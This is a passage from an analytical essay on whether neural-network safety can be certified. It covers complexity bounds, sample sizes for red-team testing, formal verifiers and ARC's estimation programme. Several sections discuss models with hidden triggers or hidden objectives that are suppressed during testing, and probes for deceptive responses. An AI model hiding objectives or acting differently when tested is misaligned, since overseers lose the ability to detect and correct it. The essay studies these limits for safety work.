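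The two terms on the right-hand side of the Occam bound reflect this trade-off. A code that gives short codewords to useless models makes the second term small but leaves the training error large. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a coin toss decides each of 50,000 yes-or-no labels. By the counting argument, fewer than one in a thousand such sets of labels has a model of under 49,990 bits that reproduces it. For a 50,000-bit model that has memorised all the labels, the exact version of the zero-error bound, 1 − (δ × 2^(−K))^(1/n), gives a true error of at most 50.003%, and the actual error on new coin tosses is 50%.

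Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data, unlike coin tosses, tend to have low complexity, and that neural networks are also biased toward low complexity. If so, good models with short descriptions exist for the problems people care about, and training tends to find them.

### A short model or a short process

The Occam bound requires the learned model to have a short description, which a developer can check by compressing the model file. Other theories assume that the process that generated the data has a short description, which nobody can check by compression. A short description of the process doesn't guarantee a short description of the model, because a network could memorise the labels as a long table even if a one-line program produced them.

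Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, connect the two in a theorem that they first posted in 2024. They define a small programming language with whole-number variables, addition, multiplication, comparisons, if-statements and loops. Their proof has four steps:

1. For every program in this language, there is a neural network that gives the same output on all inputs up to a chosen size N.
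2. That network has a short description, because a loop in the program becomes a block of layers that repeats, and the code can state the block once along with the number of repetitions.
3. The shortest network that fits the training data is no longer than this one, so both belong to a limited set of networks with short descriptions.
4. Two networks from that set that disagree on a large share of inputs are unlikely to agree on every training example.

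The shortest network that fits the data therefore probably agrees with the program on most new inputs. For an error of at most ε, the theorem requires

n = (c L³V² ln B + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples, where L is the number of statements in the program, V the number of variables, B the largest value that any variable takes, and c a constant that Chatterjee and Sudijono don't specify.

The main example is a program that checks whether a number is prime. It has 11 statements and 9 variables, and B is N². The network is trained only on random numbers labelled "prime" or "not prime". If c were 1, an error of 1% on numbers up to a million would require about 300 million examples, far more than there are numbers in that range. The theorem becomes impressive for very large N, because the required sample grows only with the logarithm of N. For numbers of up to 100 digits, about 500 billion examples would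 reduce the error to one in 10,000, and almost every number the network was later given would be absent from its training data.

The theorem also tolerates some wrong labels. If a small share are wrong, the shortest network that fits all the labels has an error roughly proportional to that share. The more serious restriction is that the theorem concerns the shortest network that fits the data, which ordinary training doesn't search for. Chatterjee and Sudijono can extend the guarantee to networks slightly longer than the program's own network, but someone would still have to show that training finds one.

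Solomonoff's prediction bound assumes only that a short program generates the data. His ideal predictor considers every program that could have produced the data, gives more initial weight to shorter ones, and updates the weights after each observation. *From SLT to AIT*, a derivation written at Goodfire AI, adapts the bound to predicting labels from inputs. If a 1,000-bit program determines every label, the predictor's total loss is at most about 1,000 bits, however many predictions it makes. It loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct label a probability of one half or less, so this can happen only about 1,000 times.

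This bound doesn't require independent examples or even a fixed input distribution. A predictor that learned to drive in summer would still be within its 1,000-bit limit after the first snow. But all of the loss remaining under that limit could fall in the first snowy week. The bound also requires the predictor to keep learning the correct answers as it goes, which a network doesn't do if its weights are fixed after training.

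The ideal predictor is also uncomputable. *From SLT to AIT* therefore derives a weaker version for programs with limited length, memory and running time, in which the predictor's total loss is at most that of any such program plus the program's length. The paper then replaces programs with the weights of a neural network. The predictor averages over all settings of the weights within some range, and the bound uses a measure of how rare good settings are instead of program length. If one setting in 2^1000 closely matches a good predictor on every possible input, the bound is that predictor's loss plus about 1,000 bits.

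This result doesn't directly apply to a finished network, because ordinary training produces one setting of the weights, not an average over all of them. The derivation also leaves open whether good settings are common for functions that have short programs, and its author doubts that they are common in every kind of network.

### What the bound limits

The Occam bound puts an upper limit on a network's average loss over the distribution that the training examples came from. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, this average is the error rate. The bound also holds for any other loss between 0 and 1, because Hoeffding's inequality does. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) states its bounds for any loss in that range that compares two strings of text. It derives the description length from the overall magnitude of a network's weights, so a network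 with many small weights can still have a short description.

The usual loss for language models measures how little probability the model gave to the token that came next. This loss has no upper limit, because the probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. The standard remedy is to mix a small amount of uniform guessing into the model's predictions, which caps the loss. *Requential Coding* (2026) uses a bound of this kind, in which the penalty depends on the compressed size of the model divided by the number of training tokens. A larger model can therefore get a better guarantee than a smaller one if it fits the data better and compresses well enough.

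A low next-token loss is not evidence of safety. If the training text contains instructions for making a poison, a model lowers its loss by predicting them accurately. To certify anything about harm, a developer would have to replace the next-token loss with a harm score. They could draw 50,000 prompts independently, have people label each reply 1 if harmful and 0 if not, and train an adaptor to reduce the average. If 2% of the replies are still harmful after training and the adaptor is 10,000 bits, the Occam bound certifies a harm rate of at most 28% on prompts from the same source. A test on 50,000 fresh prompts with the same 2% result would certify a rate of at most 2.5%.

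## The case that neither can certify

Random testing and complexity bounds both support conclusions about untested inputs. Critics reply that a network could do anything on those inputs, that the failure rates people need are too low to measure, and that mathematical logic limits what anyone can verify.

### Untested inputs

Suppose a classifier takes strings of 100 bits, answers yes or no, and passes tests on 1,000 different inputs. Then 2^(2^100 − 1000) different functions give the same answers on those 1,000 inputs. For any untested input, half of these functions answer yes and half answer no, so the test results alone give no information about the classifier's answer.

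The no-free-lunch theorems turn this observation into a limit on learning. As Goldblum and colleagues recount, Wolpert proved in 1996 that if all ways of labelling the inputs are equally likely, every learning method has an average accuracy of 50% on examples it hasn't seen. A later version, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, doesn't assume equal likelihood. It shows that for every learning method, there is a task on which it will probably do badly and another method would do perfectly.

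Goldblum and colleagues object to the assumption of equal likelihood, because almost all possible labellings are incompressible. They prove their own version of the theorem to show that incompressibility is what makes learning impossible. Suppose chance alone picks each of n labels from C equally likely classes, and measure a classifier's loss by −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier then has an average loss on those labels of at least

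log₂ C − (K + 2 log₂ K + log₂(1/δ) + c) / n,

where K is the classifier's Kolmogorov complexity and c is a small constant. For 50,000 random yes-or-no labels, a 10,000-bit classifier can't get its loss below about 0.8 bits, and blind guessing already achieves 1 bit.

Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the real labels of two standard photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The compressed labels were much shorter than a plain list, even counting the size of the network and the decompression program, which is almost never possible with random labels.

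They also find that networks prefer simple patterns, even outside the field they were designed for. They turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images with one pixel per column, and trained an image-recognition network on them. An Occam bound accounted for most of the network's accuracy. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and GPT-2 favoured simple sequences even before training, when its weights were random.

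This is a good reply to the claim that anything could happen on the next input, but a weaker reply to the fear of a trigger, because a trigger can be simple too. A classifier that errs whenever the first forty bits are all ones needs just one more "if" statement than a correct classifier. Its description is therefore only slightly longer, and a mild preference for short descriptions would hardly exclude it. Goldblum and colleagues themselves separate the no-free-lunch question from failures on adversarial inputs or inputs from a new distribution.

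A claim about a failure rate needs no assumption about simplicity to withstand the no-free-lunch argument. The zero-failure bound holds for any fixed network, so it holds for every function that the argument counts.

Someone who assumes that all labellings are equally likely will still expect the network to be wrong on half of the remaining inputs after it passes 1,000 tests. That calculation is correct, but under the same assumption, the chance of 1,000 passes was only 2^−1000, or about one in 10^301. Seeing those passes is therefore an excellent reason to abandon the assumption.

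The argument rules out worst-case claims based on a sample. Neither 1,000 passed tests nor an Occam bound can show that no input causes a failure.

### One failure in a billion

Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in thirty years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the requirement is not unreasonable.

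By the zero-failure bound, showing a failure rate below 10^−9 per hour with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with a 10^−9 chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but they say that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten at a time.

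Fixing each fault as it appears can also take too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolate from a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six rounds of repair. To meet the aviation target at ten inputs per second, the rate would have to fall to 2.8 × 10^−15 per input. If the observed trend continued, this would take 23 repairs, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

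Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because testing tends to reveal the frequent faults early, leaving the rare ones. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the developer needs another long run without failures to trust the repaired program. This problem is at least as serious for neural networks, because retraining can change all of a network's weights at once.

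Complexity bounds need even more data. If a network can be described in 10,000 bits and makes no mistakes on its training examples, the zero-error Occam bound would need about 6.9 trillion independent examples to reach 10^−9.

Testing is less hopeless for a network that answers separate questions than for a flight controller. If the limit is 10^−9 per input instead of per hour, the tester needs 3 billion inputs. At a tenth of a second each, that takes 9.5 years on one machine or three and a half days on 1,000. Butler and Finelli allow a similar exception for slow systems that a tester can run much faster than real time. On their assumptions, a system that receives one input a day would need 1.32 years of testing instead of 1.14 million.

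Looking back on the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They think the limit then comes from doubts about the test equipment and the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is correct. If an automatic oracle misses half of all failures at random, the bound on the failure rate doubles. If it raises one false alarm per million tests, people have to review 3,000 false alarms in a run of 3 billion. If it always misses one type of failure, the tests provide no bound on that type.

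### What prior evidence can save

Evidence from outside the tests can reduce the number of trials needed, but how much depends on what the evidence rules out. Littlewood and Strigini argue that good engineering practice and proofs of correctness are evidence that a program has no faults, not that it has any particular failure rate above zero. They call the strength of this evidence the probability of perfection.

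Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a program is perfect, and want to be 99.9% sure that its failure rate is no higher than 10^−9. In the worst case, a faulty program would fail only slightly more often than that. By Bayes' rule, the tests must then cut the odds of a fault by a factor of ten, which takes 2.3 billion trials without a failure. Engineers who started with even odds of a fault would need 6.9 billion, so being 99% sure in advance saves only two thirds of the trials.

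If the engineers also know that any fault in the program would cause a failure at least once in 10,000 trials, they need about 23,000 trials instead of 2.3 billion. Almost all of this reduction comes from ruling out rare faults. A trigger is a rare fault, so a tester who can't rule out triggers on other grounds doesn't get the reduction.

The limit on what can be certified depends on the system, the available evidence and what engineers know about similar systems, so it can change as knowledge improves. Some readers took the 1993 paper to imply a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but Littlewood and Strigini deny this.

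### How much a clean result is worth

Safety tests of language models use far fewer than a billion prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. (A red team is a group that tries to make a model misbehave.) Kaur compares a model that gives harmful replies at a rate p with a safer model at half that rate. If n independent prompts produce no harmful reply, the odds of the riskier model shrink by the factor

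[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p = 1%, a clean result divides the odds that the tested model is the riskier one by about 14. If p = 0.1%, it divides them by only 1.3, because both models would often pass.

The table gives the number of clean prompts that Kaur calculates for each kind of claim.

| Harm rate p | To show a rate below p with 95% confidence | To shift the odds tenfold | To shift the odds a hundredfold |
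|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough to support every claim in the first row but none in the other three rows. Kaur therefore says that safety benchmarks work well for common harms and badly for rare ones, and rejects the view that they are worthless.

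Kaur also proves what the paper calls an impossibility theorem. If a tester can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds of the riskier model when the harm rate p is below about 0.0014%. The impossibility comes from this limit on prompts, since about 1.4 billion would be enough to halve the odds at a harm rate of one in a billion.

Kaur points out that with 520 prompts and a harm rate above about 0.13%, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful reply. This is easy to misread, because a single harmful reply counts against the model only when the harm rate is below about 0.27%. At a rate of 1%, the riskier model would give about five harmful replies on average and the safer model between two and three, so a single harmful reply is also evidence for the safer model.

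How far the odds need to shift depends on the stakes and on prior evidence. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Starting from even odds, the regulator needs a hundredfold shift. If earlier evidence favours safety by ten to one, a tenfold shift is enough, which halves the number of prompts needed.

Skilled testers can sometimes avoid these sample sizes. Suppose an expert red team would break a risky model in 90% of its campaigns and an acceptable model in 10%. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is risky by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 ordinary prompts would at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the team would break an acceptable model in 85% of its campaigns, even five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than that one. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration. A developer could measure the team's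 success rate on risky models by letting it attack a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never publish the team's success rate on them.

A whole campaign counts as one trial, since an expert who sends a hundred prompts chooses each one in light of the last reply. Even when the prompts are fixed, the published numbers can leave the number of failures unclear. Anthropic's report on an older model, Claude 2, records that 4 of 328 prompts led to a reply worse than a standard refusal. But the testers had drawn five replies to each prompt, and Kaur points out that the report doesn't give the number of bad replies among the 1,640. Users would want to know the rate per reply, since they receive individual replies.

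### What a theory cannot prove

Chaitin's theorem of 1974 shows that no sound formal theory can prove that a particular string's Kolmogorov complexity exceeds a certain limit, which depends on the theory. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, and it is sound if everything it proves is true. A computer can list all the theory's proofs one by one, so a program can search them for a proof that some particular string has a complexity greater than n, and then print that string. The program needs a fixed number of bits, c, to describe the theory and the search, and at most about 2 log₂ n more to state n. If it prints a string, the complexity of that string is at most c + 2 log₂ n, but the theory has proved that it is greater than n. For any n larger than c + 2 log₂ n, this is a contradiction, so no such proof exists.

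If c were 10,000 bits, for example, the theory couldn't prove that any specific string has a complexity above about 10,030 bits, even though the counting argument shows that nearly all long strings do.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) applies this argument to AI safety. Hasan represents each interaction with an AI system as a string x containing an input, the system's output and a policy. The interaction complies if the output satisfies the policy on that input. Hasan assumes that compliant interactions are plentiful, so some of them are very complex. He then proves that, for any sound theory and any large enough n, the theory can't prove of any x that it complies and has complexity greater than n. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above any given level of complexity.

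Hasan's theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A theory that proves both a statement about x's complexity and the statement "x complies" also proves the complexity statement alone, so Chaitin's theorem already rules out every proof that Hasan's theorem rules out. Compliance plays no part in the argument, and the same proof would work if we replaced "x complies" with "x contains an even number of ones". Hasan's conclusion drops the complexity statement and keeps only the compliance statement, which the theorem doesn't show to be unprovable.

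A policy that permits every output shows the gap between proving that an interaction is complex and proving that it complies. Every interaction, however complex, complies with this policy, and a theory can prove this in one line. Hasan's theorem still holds, because the theory can't prove that a given interaction is complex. But a verifier can certify every compliant interaction without knowing its complexity.

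The same is true of many useful policies. Suppose a car must stay at least two metres from every object. Given the positions of the objects and the planned path, a program can check this with a finite calculation, and that calculation translates into a proof in any theory that includes basic arithmetic. A more complex scene may need a longer proof, but a proof exists whenever the car complies.

Some policies have compliant cases that no fixed verifier can certify. One example is a rule that any program written by an AI system must run forever. Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no computer can list all the programs that obey this rule, and a sound verifier that certified all of them would provide such a list. Hasan's conclusion is true for this policy, but because no program can decide which programs obey the rule, not because the compliant programs are complex.

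Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. The design is sensible, but it works only if compliance is usually provable, and the program that checks the proofs is itself a fixed verifier.

It is also logically possible to certify a whole network against a policy that a program can check. A digital network with a maximum input length accepts a finite number of inputs, so a proof could in principle check each one. Nobody could finish that proof for a model with 2^1,000,000 possible inputs, so certifying one in practice depends on whether a much shorter proof exists.

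### Properties that outputs may not show

Some governments now want evidence about properties that a model's outputs may never reveal. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, give the example of a hidden objective, a goal the model pursues without showing it in tests. They accept that output tests can establish that a model has some capability, or put limits on its bias. But they argue that test records cannot prove a hidden objective absent, because a model that suppresses one during testing produces the same record as a model that never had one.

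Kaur's formula gives the same result. If a test finds a failure equally often in a model with the objective and in one without it, a clean test doesn't change the odds that the model has the objective, however many prompts the tester uses.

A network can distinguish tests from ordinary use only by differences in its inputs. If testers sample independently from the distribution of inputs it will receive in use, the usual bound on its failure rate holds, whatever its objectives. Random testing fails to reveal harm from a hidden objective only when the network's inputs change after the tests or the harm is too rare to appear in testing.

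Seth and Sankarapu define the "audit gap" as the difference between the access independent evaluators have and the access that a law's accepted evidence requires. They place both on a five-level scale that runs from outputs alone, through documentation and partial access to the weights, to higher levels of access. Of their seven main examples, California's SB-53 gets the worst rating, because they judge that its claims about catastrophic risk require access that independent evaluators don't currently have. Singapore's AI Verify gets the best, because ordinary tests can measure many of the properties it covers. These ratings depend partly on judgement, and Seth and Sankarapu checked the primary legal text for only four of the 21 instruments in their full list.

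Their remedy is to give evaluators some evidence from inside the model. Suppose a developer claims that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. The developer would have to show that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, recognises the requests that call for a refusal, and that switching off particular components makes refusals much rarer. The developer would also have to compare the model before and after safety training to show that this mechanism appeared during that training. An independent evaluator would then repeat all three measurements on secure hardware that keeps the weights secret.

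To show that such methods can work, Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Even with such high accuracy, if only one response in 10,000 were deceptive, the probes would flag about 100 honest responses for each deceptive one they caught.

Seth and Sankarapu concede that the study of networks' internals is not yet mature enough to close the gap, and that a developer could train a model to satisfy a probe without making it safer. They therefore propose a voluntary trial instead of a legal requirement. If independent evaluators can't reproduce the results, Seth and Sankarapu think governments should narrow the safety claims they ask developers to prove.

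## The case for reasoning from the network's internals

A certificate deduced from a network's weights would not depend on which inputs a tester sampled, so it could cover a trigger that no sample contains. Formal verifiers already deduce worst-case claims about small regions of inputs. Other researchers have proved how accurate a tiny network is over all its inputs, and ARC hopes to handle large networks by replacing proofs with estimates.

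### What a verifier proves

A formal verifier that sees only a network's outputs must try every input to prove a worst-case claim, because any input it skips might be the only one that fails. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states that, in the worst case, a black-box verifier that never wrongly declares a network safe needs about as many queries as there are inputs. Practical verifiers therefore use the network's weights.

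The basic method is to calculate with ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. Suppose a tiny network computes r(x) − r(x − 1), where r turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, and we want to prove that the output stays above −0.5 whenever x is between 0 and 2. Over that range, r(x) is between 0 and 2 and r(x − 1) is between 0 and 1, so their difference is between −1 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the property, because it includes numbers below −0.5. The real output is always between 0 and 1, but the calculation misses this because it ignores that both terms contain the same x.

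The verifier can tighten the result by splitting the range at x = 1. Below 1, r(x − 1) is zero, so the output is between 0 and 1. Above 1, r(x) is between 1 and 2 and r(x − 1) is between 0 and 1, so the output is between 0 and 2. The output is not negative in either half, which proves the property.

Each split creates more pieces to check, and a large network may need an enormous number of them. The general problem is NP-hard, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. Verifiers for large networks therefore tend to be sound but incomplete. If such a verifier reports a proof, the property holds, but the verifier may give no answer even when the network is safe.

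### How far verifiers reach

An annual competition tests these tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the latest round, held in July. Each task consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

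The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The winner's 94% partly reflects the choice of tasks, which had to fit a limit on total running time. The table shows some of the networks.

| Task | Weights | Inputs that the property covers |
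|---|---|---|
| Keeping a controlled system safe | 1,000–4,000 | Every state within fixed limits |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | A box around a sentence and its rewordings, each turned into 30 numbers |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | Ranges for five measurements |
| Labelling photographs with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 of the brightness scale |
| Labelling photographs with VGG16 | 138 million | Changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

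VGG16 is the largest network here, but Mistral Large 3 has almost 5,000 times as many weights. The transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) are tiny because the task was deliberately designed around shallow, narrow ones. In the sentence task, a language model turns each sentence into numbers, but the proof covers only the small classifier that reads those numbers. It doesn't cover rewordings whose numbers fall outside the box.

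Work on real language models is at an earlier stage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculates guaranteed bounds for GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. The bounds cover attention, the step that determines how much each word draws on the others, in single layers near the input. They are still far from a bound on the text the model produces.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, though this has drawbacks. Kaulen trained a classifier that labels 83.5% of a standard set of test photographs correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% keep their correct label under any change of up to 2/255. A wider version of the network labelled 85.4% correctly, but the verifier certified only 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph.

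Verifiers can also have bugs. Agate, a new tool, gave 955 incorrect or unsupported answers in the competition, partly because of a last-minute programming error. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 and the winner gave one. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no comparable check on a claim that no counterexample exists, so relying on a verifier's certificate currently also means assuming that the verifier works. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that another program can check.

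### Proving how accurate a network is

Most verified properties cover only inputs close to a given one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead proved lower bounds on a network's accuracy over all its inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all, and the networks got 99.92% of them right on average.

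Gross and colleagues then worked out how the networks did it. The attention step gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as it would give the next lower whole number, and the network copies whatever has the most weight. If the input is 10, 9, 9, 9, for example, the 10 gets about 53% of the weight, more than the three 9s combined.

They used this account to write 102 proof strategies. Each is a calculation on the weights whose result can never exceed the true accuracy. The longest runs the network on every input. A much shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average, which means that if the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences built from the same numbers.

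The shortest proofs do not use even this list of simpler sequences. They describe the main pattern in the network's attention scores with a few numbers and assume the worst case for everything left over. The table gives average results for five strategies.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
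| Bound whole groups of simpler sequences at once | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with two further approximations | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Bound whole groups, but without the "mean+diff trick" | 2 million | 34.9% |

The "mean+diff trick" fixes the same kind of problem that arose in the range calculation for r(x) − r(x − 1). Two terms depend on a shared number, and taking the worst case of each separately lets that number have two different values at once. The trick moves most of the dependence on the shared number into one term before taking the worst cases. This doubles the accuracy the proof can guarantee, with almost no extra calculation.

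Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same length gave better bounds when the network followed the simple account more closely. A bound therefore certifies the network's behaviour and also measures how much of it someone has understood.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Each approximation leaves a small error, and in the real network these errors largely fail to build up. But a proof has to allow for the worst combination unless someone can show why it doesn't occur. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the attention step's weight matrices separately, the resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude above the true error, which made the proof useless. Their network had a single layer, so the problem will probably be much worse in a network with a hundred.

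Sampling does better if the goal is just to certify average accuracy. If one of these networks got eight of 10,000 random inputs wrong, Clopper and Pearson's method would certify an accuracy of at least 99.85% with 95% confidence. The short proofs establish much lower minimum accuracies, but with certainty.

### The matching sampling principle

Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing the worst-case assumption and estimating how errors typically combine. ARC, which funded their work, has made this its main programme, and wants its estimates to be at least as accurate as those from sampling in the same time.

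ARC wants to reason from a network's internals so that it can train networks against catastrophes that are too rare to sample. Suppose a detector marks an output as catastrophic only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the structure of the network and the detector shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6, or 10^−18. Estimating this probability directly by random sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Estimating each condition separately takes about a million samples, so a rough answer needs only about three million in total.

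The estimate in this example assumes that the three conditions are independent. Suppose instead that in one of every 10,000 cases where the first condition holds, the other two hold as well. The probability of a catastrophe is then at least 10^−10, a hundred million times the estimate. Three million samples would almost certainly not reveal this, so the certificate would be only as reliable as the deduction that the conditions are independent.

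The matching sampling principle is ARC's general claim that such deductions are possible. In its simplest form, it says that every network architecture has an estimator G, an algorithm that takes three things: the weights θ, an explanation π of the network's structure, and a tolerance ε. For any weights, there must be an explanation no longer than a constant multiple of the weights themselves, such that G meets these requirements for every ε:

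1. G takes no longer than a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. The squared error of G's estimate is at most ε² × Var, where Var is the variance of the network's output on random inputs.
3. G is mechanistic.

The limits on G's time and error come from sampling. With ε = 0.01, averaging the network's outputs on 10,000 random inputs would give an expected squared error of 0.0001 × Var. G has to match that error in about the same time.

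ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, it means that G must deduce its estimate from the network's structure. Suppose a network takes n bits and outputs 0 or 1, and the explanation gives no reason to expect an average output other than zero. G runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator should give 100/2^n, because only those 100 outputs have been computed and there is no known reason for the others to be similar. If the network always outputs 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, but G may use the fact only if the explanation supplies it.

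The word "mechanistic" is undefined, but without it the principle would be nearly trivial, because an estimator could simply sample. ARC's rule of thumb, which it admits is not entirely correct, is that a mechanistic estimator avoids random and pseudorandom sampling.

This version of the principle also failed, because the explanation could just state the network's average output and G could copy it. To prevent this, ARC divides each input into a context c and a remainder x. G must now estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c, and the limit applies to its error averaged over all contexts. An explanation no longer than the network can't list the answers for every context, so it has to contain something more general.

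### Why deduction might keep up

ARC defends the principle by arguing that a difference too large to be chance must have a cause, which an explanation can describe. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits as input, and a simple calculation predicts that it outputs 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49% of the time. Sampling would reveal the difference after about 10,000 runs.

One possible cause is that parts of the circuit share inputs. For example, a circuit might output 1 only when both inputs in each of two pairs, (x₁, x₂) and (x₂, x₃), are 1. Treating the pairs as independent gives an average output of 1/16, but the true average is 1/8 because both pairs contain x₂. An explanation can include the shared input, which lets the estimator correct the figure without running the circuit.

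Alternatively, the output might depend on only the first ten bits, and happen to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations for no deeper reason. Given an explanation that only ten bits matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations. If it has time to check only 512, it should assume that the rest are split evenly, and it will then do only slightly better than a sampler. This is why ARC aims to match sampling in every case. It expects to beat sampling by a wide margin on trained networks, which have much more structure.

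The principle assumes that the network's behaviour has an explanation that an algorithm can use. Unlike the Occam bound, it doesn't assume that the network is simple. The explanation may be about as long as the weights, and the error limit contains no penalty for its length. ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanation.

If a table contains a million yes-or-no answers, each decided by a coin toss, an Occam bound is useless for it. An estimator that uses the table's lack of pattern can still put the share of yes answers at 50%, with a typical error of about 0.05 percentage points. An estimate from a random sample of 10,000 answers would typically be wrong by 0.5 percentage points.

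Compression could still help ARC reach its goal. One approach it considers is to build an estimator that works whenever the weights can't be efficiently compressed, and to use the compressed form of any other network as its explanation. ARC hopes that any structure that could mislead the estimator would also make the network compressible. But this would be a way to prove the principle, which doesn't itself require short descriptions.

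### The no-coincidence conjecture

Whether such explanations always exist is partly a mathematical question. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from an idea of the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect an explanation, even if they couldn't find a proof.

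The conjecture makes this precise with reversible circuits, which map 3n-bit strings to 3n-bit strings and never send two inputs to the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) such inputs, and if the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a 2^−n chance of producing such an output. With n = 10, about a thousand of the million inputs should do so. The chance that none does is about e^−1024, or one in 10^445.

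Some circuits do have this property. One that flips every bit turns all the final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that there is a fast checking algorithm V that reads a circuit and a piece of advice, and meets two conditions. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short advice makes V accept. For 99% of random circuits, no advice does. ("Fast" and "short" mean that the time and length grow at most like a fixed power of the circuit's size.)

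An earlier version of the conjecture used circuits with a single output bit and treated always outputting 1 as the coincidence. It failed because V could test a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1, without advice. Many deep random circuits also output the same value on every input, so the property wasn't surprising. Reversible circuits avoid both problems, but the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that a cleverer use of sampling might defeat the new version too.

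Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, have reason to be cautious about the conjecture. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, rather than 99% of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean every puzzle with no solution has a short proof that none exists, even when the only known method is to search through all the candidates. Most complexity theorists think this is false. The weaker condition avoids the equivalence by letting V wrongly accept some circuits.

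Those mistakes matter for certification. A circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest without any pattern has about a 37% chance of having the property. V must accept every circuit that has it, and since nothing visible distinguishes those from the others, V will presumably accept all circuits of this kind, including the roughly 63% that lack the property. A regulator could therefore treat V's approval as evidence that the property is plausible, but not as proof.

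Cryptographers have shown that someone can scramble a network to hide its structure from anyone who inspects it. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because the advice could contain the original circuit and the exact scrambling steps, which V could repeat. But the person who needs that explanation may not have access to it.

The conjecture may also be impossible to prove. The Alignment Research Center thinks that if it is true, it is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property purely by luck. A refutation would still be informative, since it might lead the organisation to give up its belief that networks can be explained in this sense and change its research direction.

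### From circuits to networks

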